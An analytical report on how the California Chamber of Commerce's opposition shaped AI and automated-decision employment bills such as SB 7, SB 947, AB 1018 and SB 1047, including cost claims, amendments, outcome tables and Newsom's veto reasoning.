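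Most of the other cost claims come without estimates. The Chamber said AB 1018's audits would raise prices and make California the most expensive state for compliance, but its letter gave no figure for them. It also gave no figure when it added AB 2027 and SB 951 to the Cost Driver list. Legislative committees' summaries of the coalition's case against SB 947 include no estimate either. Officials have estimated some public costs. LAist reported that legislative staff thought AB 1018 could cost state and local agencies and the courts hundreds of millions of dollars. A California Legislature analysis of SB 7 put the Labor Commissioner's minimum enforcement cost at about $603,000 in the first year. Neither figure covers private employers' costs.

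Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that she had no plan to amend AB 1018 but was committed to bringing down costs where it made sense. She was offering to negotiate over the bill's cost more than answering the complaint that it was too broad.

### Overlap with civil rights and privacy rules

The Chamber argues that discrimination by software is already illegal, because civil rights laws protect people whatever tool an employer uses. It has offered to sponsor a bill to confirm this. State civil rights rules that took effect on October 1, 2025 expressly prohibit employers from using an automated decision system that discriminates, as CalChamber's *Legislature Returns for Busy Final Month* (2025) told members.

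This is a good reason not to rewrite discrimination law, but a weaker reason to oppose testing. A rejected applicant usually can't see how a system scored everyone else, so they may miss a pattern that a test across many applicants can reveal. Discrimination law also doesn't help a worker whom a system wrongly flags for a reason unrelated to race, sex or another protected trait.

The Chamber also objected to AB 1018's definition of "disparate impact," a term for harm that falls more heavily on one group. It said a tool could have a disparate impact under the bill without violating civil rights law. Lawmakers amended the bill to limit the definition to internal compliance and to state that it did not change the standards for civil rights claims. But the Chamber noted that a business's compliance with AB 1018 could still be relevant evidence in some discrimination suits.

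SB 947 overlapped with rules on automated decisions that California's privacy agency had adopted in September 2025. In April 2026, staff of the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement asked in *SB 947* (2026) what gaps in those rules the bill was meant to fill. One answer is that the privacy law covers only some for-profit businesses, as SHRM, an association of HR professionals, noted when discussing SB 7. Public agencies and many small companies fall outside it. SB 947 also lets employers skip substantially similar notices under other state laws, but businesses covered by the privacy law must still follow the privacy agency's rules. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), the duties in SB 947 will be "layered on top" of existing regulations.

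### Lawsuits and penalties

AB 1018 would allow civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation without proof that anyone was harmed. The Chamber compared this with the state privacy law, which caps fines at $2,500, or $7,500 for an intentional violation. It also complained that the bill was unclear about whether an error in one assessment was a single violation or one for each person affected. Depending on the answer, a small mistake in a system used on 1,000 people could cost up to $25,000 or up to $25 million. The Chamber asked for 60 days to fix violations before any penalty.

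Its criticism of SB 7 was less accurate by the time the bill reached its final form. In September 2025, CalChamber's *Vague, Broad Definitions Plague Bills to Regulate AI* (2025) warned that almost anyone could sue and that workers could "correct" any data, such as a record of clocking in late. The final bill allowed no private lawsuits and gave workers no operative right to make corrections. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) still mentions a right to "access and correct" data among the things employers had to describe to workers, probably left over from an earlier version.

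SB 947 originally let workers sue, but McNerney dropped this too. Its penalty is only $500 per violation, but the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek punitive damages and attorney's fees. If the other side shows that the employer used an ADS in a disciplinary decision, the employer must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Careful employers will probably keep records even when they think a score played a small part.

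### Confidential information and useful tools

The Chamber warned that AB 1018's auditors would see developers' trade secrets but would not be held to a standard of care or be liable for leaks. It acknowledged that the bill protected trade secrets but wanted stricter confidentiality. It also objected to having to keep records for ten years, because privacy law bars businesses from keeping personal information longer than they need it.

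The coalition's concern with SB 947 was workplace investigations. The March version required employers to give a disciplined worker the evidence they had used to corroborate an ADS output, which the coalition said could expose witness statements or legal advice. The final law largely resolves this objection because it requires only a description of the employee's own data, with other people's information anonymized.

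The two sides disagreed more sharply over fraud detection. The March version banned "predictive behavior analysis" of workers. The coalition replied that banks use predictive systems to find fraud, including fraud by employees. But the California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, gave fraud detection as an example of harm. It said that Teramind, a monitoring company, offers software that can flag workers as likely to steal based on their debts or spending. Debts are at most a reason to suspect what a worker might do, whereas a suspicious transfer is evidence of something that happened. The March ban could have covered both uses. The final law has no general ban on prediction, so it allows both, but an employer that relies primarily on the output to fire someone must first have a person corroborate it.

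### How SB 947 differs from SB 7

The table compares the final texts of the two bills.

| Provision | SB 7 (2025) | SB 947 (2026) | Chamber's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADS | Broad | Same | Remains |
| Employer size | All sizes, public and private | Same | Remains |
| Independent contractors | Included | Excluded | Met |
| Notice before use | To workers 30 days before a new system starts, and to job applicants; employer also keeps a list of systems | None | Met |
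| Customer ratings | Can't be the only or primary input for employment decisions | No such limit | Met |
| Human review | Reviewer considers the output and any other relevant information | Reviewer must corroborate the output, or the employer can't use it | Remains; stricter |
| Access to data | Copy of the last 12 months, once a year | Description of the data, with no yearly limit | Mostly met |
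| Notice after discipline or firing | When the employer relied primarily on an ADS | Same, and must say that a human corroborated the output | Remains |
| Private lawsuits | None | None | Met in both |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation | Remains; heavier |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer once an ADS was used | New burden |
| Federal work | Broad exemption | Exemption for certain aircraft, defense, security and space work | Narrower exemption |

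SB 947 is the milder bill, but it was at first stricter than SB 7 in at least one respect. The Chamber's coalition complained that the March version required a full investigation whenever an ADS "assists" with a decision, whether the system accounted for 1% or 99% of the decision. SB 7 had applied only when the employer relied primarily on the system, and McNerney later restored that limit. Successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that he first removed private lawsuits and later removed contractors and the right to a copy of the data.

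The stricter review rule may also require less than it appears to, because the reviewer can corroborate a score with the same data that produced it. This could catch a calculation error, but if the data are wrong, the reviewer might confirm the mistake.

### What evidence is there of harm to workers?

McNerney's main reply is that SB 947 does not ban automated systems. He said in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) that the bill keeps a human involved in critical decisions and that there are "currently no safeguards" against unjust or illegal treatment by machines. The second claim goes too far, given the civil rights and privacy rules, but those rules include no general requirement that a person check a firing. Lorena Gonzalez, the Labor Federation's president, argued for SB 7 by saying "Bosses should have souls" in Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *CA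 Legislature OKs McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act*.

The Federation cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers said they used AI for decisions about workers, including raises and layoffs. Of those, 20% let it make final decisions without human input. These figures suggest that the practice is common, but they don't measure how often the decisions are wrong.

The committee analyses give more concrete cases. In one, delivery drivers lost bonuses because cameras in their vans penalized them when other cars cut them off. In another, a journalist got high scores from a hiring tool by reading a German Wikipedia entry aloud. The Senate committee also described a man named Diallo, whose employer's computer system locked him out of his office and ended his contract because a laid-off manager hadn't renewed it in the system. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and he lost three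 weeks' pay.

These cases show that automated systems can make serious mistakes that managers struggle to correct, but the final SB 947 doesn't cover many of the cases. It doesn't cover hiring or require human review of bonuses. It excludes independent contractors, such as the Amazon Flex drivers the Federation cites, and has no rule on setting pay, which leaves out the Federation's example of nurses whose pay an app sets by algorithm. It might not have protected even Diallo, because he worked on a contract and the system seems to have followed an expired record rather than scored or classified him. McNerney met many of the Chamber's objections by narrowing the bill, but he also left out many of the workers supporters had cited to argue for it.

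The evidence behind AB 2027 and SB 951 concerns job losses and is less certain. The Assembly privacy committee, which Bauer-Kahan chairs, cited a count of 54,836 layoffs that US employers announced in 2025 and attributed to AI. It also cited a survey in which 59% of hiring managers admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders." If employers are overstating AI's role, the count may be too high. Requiring employers to give notice when technology causes layoffs could produce better information, but it could also give them a reason to name a different cause.

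## How much has the Chamber's opposition changed what became law?

CalChamber's opposition probably helped narrow several AI bills and delay rules on automated firing, but the bills and rules still became law. On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed four AI bills that the Chamber had at some point labeled Cost Drivers. The Chamber's record looks stronger in its own counts of its successes, partly because of how it counts them.

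### What the success counts leave out

The Chamber has claimed that more than 93% of Job Killers failed, and it also publishes counts for its Cost Drivers. For the 2025 session, CalChamber's *Legislative Year Ends with Strong Finish for Business* reported that only one of 29 Cost Drivers, SB 7, passed the legislature "with its most problematic provisions intact," and that Newsom then vetoed it. In July 2026, CalChamber (2026) said seven of that year's 31 Cost Drivers could still become law.

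Most bills fail whether or not the Chamber opposes them. Legislators introduced almost 2,400 bills in 2025, according to CalChamber (2025), and sent 917 to the governor, or about 38%. At that rate, 11 of the 29 Cost Drivers would have reached him, so bills on the Chamber's list did much worse than average. But the average bill is a poor comparison, because many bills are minor and have no organized opponents. Cost Drivers tend to be expensive and contested, and would often have struggled even without the Chamber's opposition.

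The Chamber also chooses which bills to count, and it revised the 2025 list through the spring and summer as bills changed. It counts some amended bills as successes. Its July 2026 article put AB 1979 among the bills that "failed to advance in their original form," although the bill was still advancing and later became law. In August 2024, Ben Golombek, the Chamber's chief of staff for policy, listed "stopping or amending down AI bills" among its big wins, CalChamber reported. Weakening a bill can be an achievement for a lobby, but a count of successes doesn't show how much the bill changed.

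Some of the Chamber's successes were temporary. The CalChamber status report of July 2026 lists 31 Cost Driver bills, 24 with a 2026 label and seven with a 2025 label. One of the seven, the workplace surveillance bill AB 1331, had been on the Senate inactive file since September 2025, and the Chamber evidently counted it as stopped. Legislators revived a narrower version after the summer recess, and Newsom signed it.

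Vetoes allow a somewhat better comparison, because every bill on the governor's desk has already passed both houses. In 2024, Newsom vetoed 21 bills that the Chamber opposed and signed 30, according to CalChamber (2024). That is a veto rate of 41%, while LAist put his overall rate that year at nearly 16%. He vetoed bills the Chamber opposed far more often than chance would suggest, but he still signed most of them. Part of the gap probably comes from the bills themselves, since Newsom often cites cost or redundancy in his vetoes, and the Chamber tends to oppose bills open to those objections.

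### What happened to the AI bills

The table covers bills on AI, automated decisions and pricing algorithms that had the Cost Driver label in the July 2026 status report, plus SB 7. All the positions except the one on SB 7 are from that report, so the Chamber may have changed some of them in August.

| Bill | Subject | Label | Last known position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 7 | Automated decisions at work | 2025 | Oppose | Vetoed October 13, 2025 |
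| SB 295 | Pricing algorithms | 2025 | Oppose | Failed in the Assembly, September 2025 |
| AB 1018 | Testing of automated decision systems | 2025 | Oppose | On the Senate inactive file as of July 2026 |
| AB 1331 | Workplace surveillance | 2025 | Oppose | Signed September 30, 2026 |
| SB 947 | Automated decisions at work | 2026 | Oppose | Signed September 30, 2026 |
| SB 951 | Layoffs caused by AI | 2026 | Oppose | Signed September 30, 2026 |
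| AB 1979 | AI in health care | 2026, later removed | Neutral | Signed September 30, 2026 |
| AB 2575 | AI in health care | 2026 | Oppose | Vetoed September 30, 2026 |
| AB 2027 | Training AI on workers' data | 2026 | Oppose | Held in Assembly Appropriations, May 2026 |
| AB 1898 | Notice of AI tools at work | 2026 | Oppose | Held in Assembly Appropriations, May 2026 |
| SB 1011 | AI at utilities | 2026 | Oppose | Senate inactive file, May 2026; died with the session |

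All of these bills except SB 7 were among the 31 "Cost Drivers" that the Chamber counted in 2026. At least five of the ten AI bills on that list reached Newsom, while only four of the other 21 bills were still moving in July. The Chamber therefore did worse against AI bills than against the rest of its list. Outside AI, it also lost on AB 1776, which it had called the largest expansion of antitrust law in world history. Newsom signed that bill earlier in September, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

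Johnson reports that Newsom vetoed two union-backed bills on AI in health care. An earlier version of the story, Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), identifies them as AB 2575 and SB 903. AB 2575 would have protected health care workers from retaliation if they refused to follow an AI recommendation. The Chamber objected to its liability provisions, which it called unworkable, and to a duty to tell workers about AI tools on request. SB 903 aimed to stop AI from replacing mental health workers, and the Chamber's position on it was Oppose Unless Amended. Both vetoes were in line with the Chamber's positions, but that doesn't show that the Chamber persuaded Newsom.

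It is even harder to say why bills stopped inside the legislature. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held AB 2027 and AB 1898 on the same day in May, and appropriations committees usually give no public reasons for holding bills. CalChamber's *Cost Drivers Fail to Move; Cost Cutters Still Alive* (2026) credited "strong opposition" from the Chamber and its allies with stopping SB 1011 and two other bills. But McNerney himself had asked to set SB 1011 aside, and no reason is on record.

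### Did amendments meet the Chamber's objections?

AB 1979 is the clearest case in which lawmakers changed a bill and the Chamber dropped its opposition. Amendments gave the Chamber the main changes it wanted while preserving the bill's purpose. They eased the oversight requirements it had complained about and replaced the liability provisions with ones it called more reasonable. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions, the signed law still keeps licensed professionals, not AI, in charge of decisions in clinical practice. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and its president called the day of the signings historic.

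Lawmakers narrowed AB 1331 much more. The 2025 version would have barred employers from monitoring workers in off-duty areas, with a penalty of $500 per employee for each violation, according to the LA Chamber's *Legislation Tracker* (2025). CalChamber said the bill would effectively prohibit security cameras, cybersecurity systems and anti-theft devices in every workplace. That was an exaggeration if the ban applied only to off-duty areas, although a camera in a break room can serve a security purpose. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the signed law as banning workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms. Employers can therefore still use cameras almost everywhere the Chamber had been worried about.

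The Chamber opposed AB 1883, another surveillance bill, but did not label it a Cost Driver. It argued that by banning tools "capable of" certain uses, the bill could cover ordinary security cameras and biometric safety systems. The signed law bans AI surveillance that infers or predicts workers' emotional states or collects data from their brains. An ordinary security camera does neither, so the new scope largely resolves that objection.

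SB 947 also lost provisions that the Chamber disliked, including private lawsuits and coverage of contractors. Gonzalez, of the Labor Federation, told CalMatters that it "should be a stronger bill." SB 951 may also have changed in a way the Chamber wanted. The Chamber had objected to requiring notice of technology's effects on hiring. The Federation's summary of the signed law mentions information for workers about layoffs caused by AI and a state study of the effects on hiring.

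These changes suggest that the Chamber had some influence, particularly on AB 1331, where it organized a coalition letter that the Los Angeles chamber joined. But the Chamber didn't necessarily secure every amendment that matched its objections. When Wiener amended SB 1047 in August 2024, for example, he said he had accepted several proposals from Anthropic, and those amendments also addressed some of the Chamber's complaints.

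### Newsom's veto messages and the Chamber's letters

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 and SB 7 overlap with the Chamber's arguments, but he rejected or left out several of them.

| Bill | Chamber's argument | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A model's size is a poor measure of danger | Agreed; smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous |
| SB 1047 | The law should target risky uses | Agreed; the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings |
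| SB 1047 | A fixed threshold would soon be out of date | Similar; rules have to keep pace with the technology |
| SB 1047 | The bill would harm innovation | Agreed that it might |
| SB 1047 | Safety rules are a federal matter | Disagreed; California may need to act alone if Congress does not |
| SB 1047 | The threats don't appear imminent | Disagreed; the state can't wait for a catastrophe |
| SB 1047 | Developers would have to guarantee safety and answer for other people's misuse | Not among his reasons |
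| SB 1047 | The shutdown duty would prevent open releases | Not among his reasons |
| SB 7 | The bill covers ordinary software | Agreed |
| SB 7 | Existing rules already deal with the problem | Similar; the state should first see how well new regulations work |
| SB 7 | It would cost employers up to $1.05 billion a year | Called the duties burdensome but gave no estimate |

On SB 1047, Newsom agreed with the Chamber mainly about which models the bill covered. He didn't adopt its complaints about guarantees and liability for misuse, which were central to its campaign. He also rejected the view that California should leave AI safety to Washington, and a year later signed SB 53. The Chamber may have helped keep SB 1047's duty of care and shutdown requirement out of state law, but it didn't get the federal approach it wanted.

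Newsom's own views may explain much of the agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that he wanted to protect the public while keeping California at the forefront of technology. Gonzalez told the paper, "His favorite word is 'innovation.'" With that outlook, Newsom could have found the bill too rigid without reading the Chamber's letter.

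Newsom's objections to SB 7 matched the Chamber's more closely. In excerpts published by the CHRO Association, he called the bill's restrictions "overly broad" and objected to burdens on employers "using even the most innocuous tools." This resembles the Chamber's complaint about scheduling software. He also wanted to assess the state's new regulations before adding a law.

Yet Newsom signed SB 947 a year later, although it kept SB 7's broad definition. McNerney had dropped the requirement that employers give notice before using a tool. This addressed much of Newsom's complaint about innocuous tools, but the Chamber remained opposed. The veto still gave employers 18 more months, since SB 7 would have taken effect on January 1, 2026, and SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027.

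### Technology companies, members of Congress and unions

The Chamber was one of many opponents of SB 1047. OpenAI publicly opposed the bill. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto it if it passed, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi criticized it. These Democrats may have mattered more to Newsom than a business lobby did, because they made it easier for him to reject a bill from his own party. Technology executives also had access to him. In September 2024 he discussed his approach to regulation onstage with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, who is godfather to Newsom's oldest child.

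Unions pushed hard for more AI regulation in 2026. In February, the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, joined the California Labor Federation and union leaders from several states in pressing Newsom on the issue. They said his decisions would affect their support for any presidential bid. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, later wrote to him that nine AI bills were "a floor" for protecting workers. Johnson reports that Newsom had traveled that September to South Carolina, the first state to vote in the 2028 Democratic primary, and that he signed seven of the nine bills.

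The Chamber opposed both SB 7 and SB 947, so its opposition alone can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 7 and signed SB 947. Before he signed SB 947, McNerney had narrowed the bill and the unions had made another veto politically riskier. It isn't possible to separate these two causes, and Newsom may have needed both. The same union campaign didn't stop him from vetoing AB 2575 and SB 903.

Even in their narrower form, the laws gave workers new protections. Annette Bernhardt, who directs the Technology and Work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, told Merchant (2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*) that this was "a breakthrough moment in tech policy," though she thought much more remained to be done.

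Lobbying money doesn't help much in judging the Chamber's influence. Shuler said that companies had spent "millions of dollars" to defeat the bills, but she didn't say who spent it or on which bills. California's official lobbying reports list an organization's total spending and the bills it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each bill. The Chamber lobbies on hundreds of bills, so its total wouldn't show how much it had spent on SB 947.

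### How *Alert* reported the 2026 session

*Alert* headlined its end-of-session article "Closing Days of Legislative Session Produce Strong Results for Business Community." CalChamber called the September 1 status of its Affordability Agenda bills "much good news" and said legislators had sent two Cost Cutters to the governor.

The headline was fair for the list as a whole, since most Cost Drivers had failed. *Alert* also announced the failure of a Cost Driver that would have banned surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set the price a customer sees. This was probably AB 2564, the only pricing bill on the list that was still advancing in July. *California's clashes over business regulation rage on as legislative session nears end* (Walters, 2026) described the fights over surveillance pricing and antitrust as business groups against unions, consumer groups, personal injury lawyers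 and environmentalists.

But at least six of the 31 bills, including AB 1979 in its amended form, had passed both houses, compared with one of 29 the year before. Newsom then signed five of the six. The Chamber therefore did worse than in 2025, when by its own account no Cost Driver became law.
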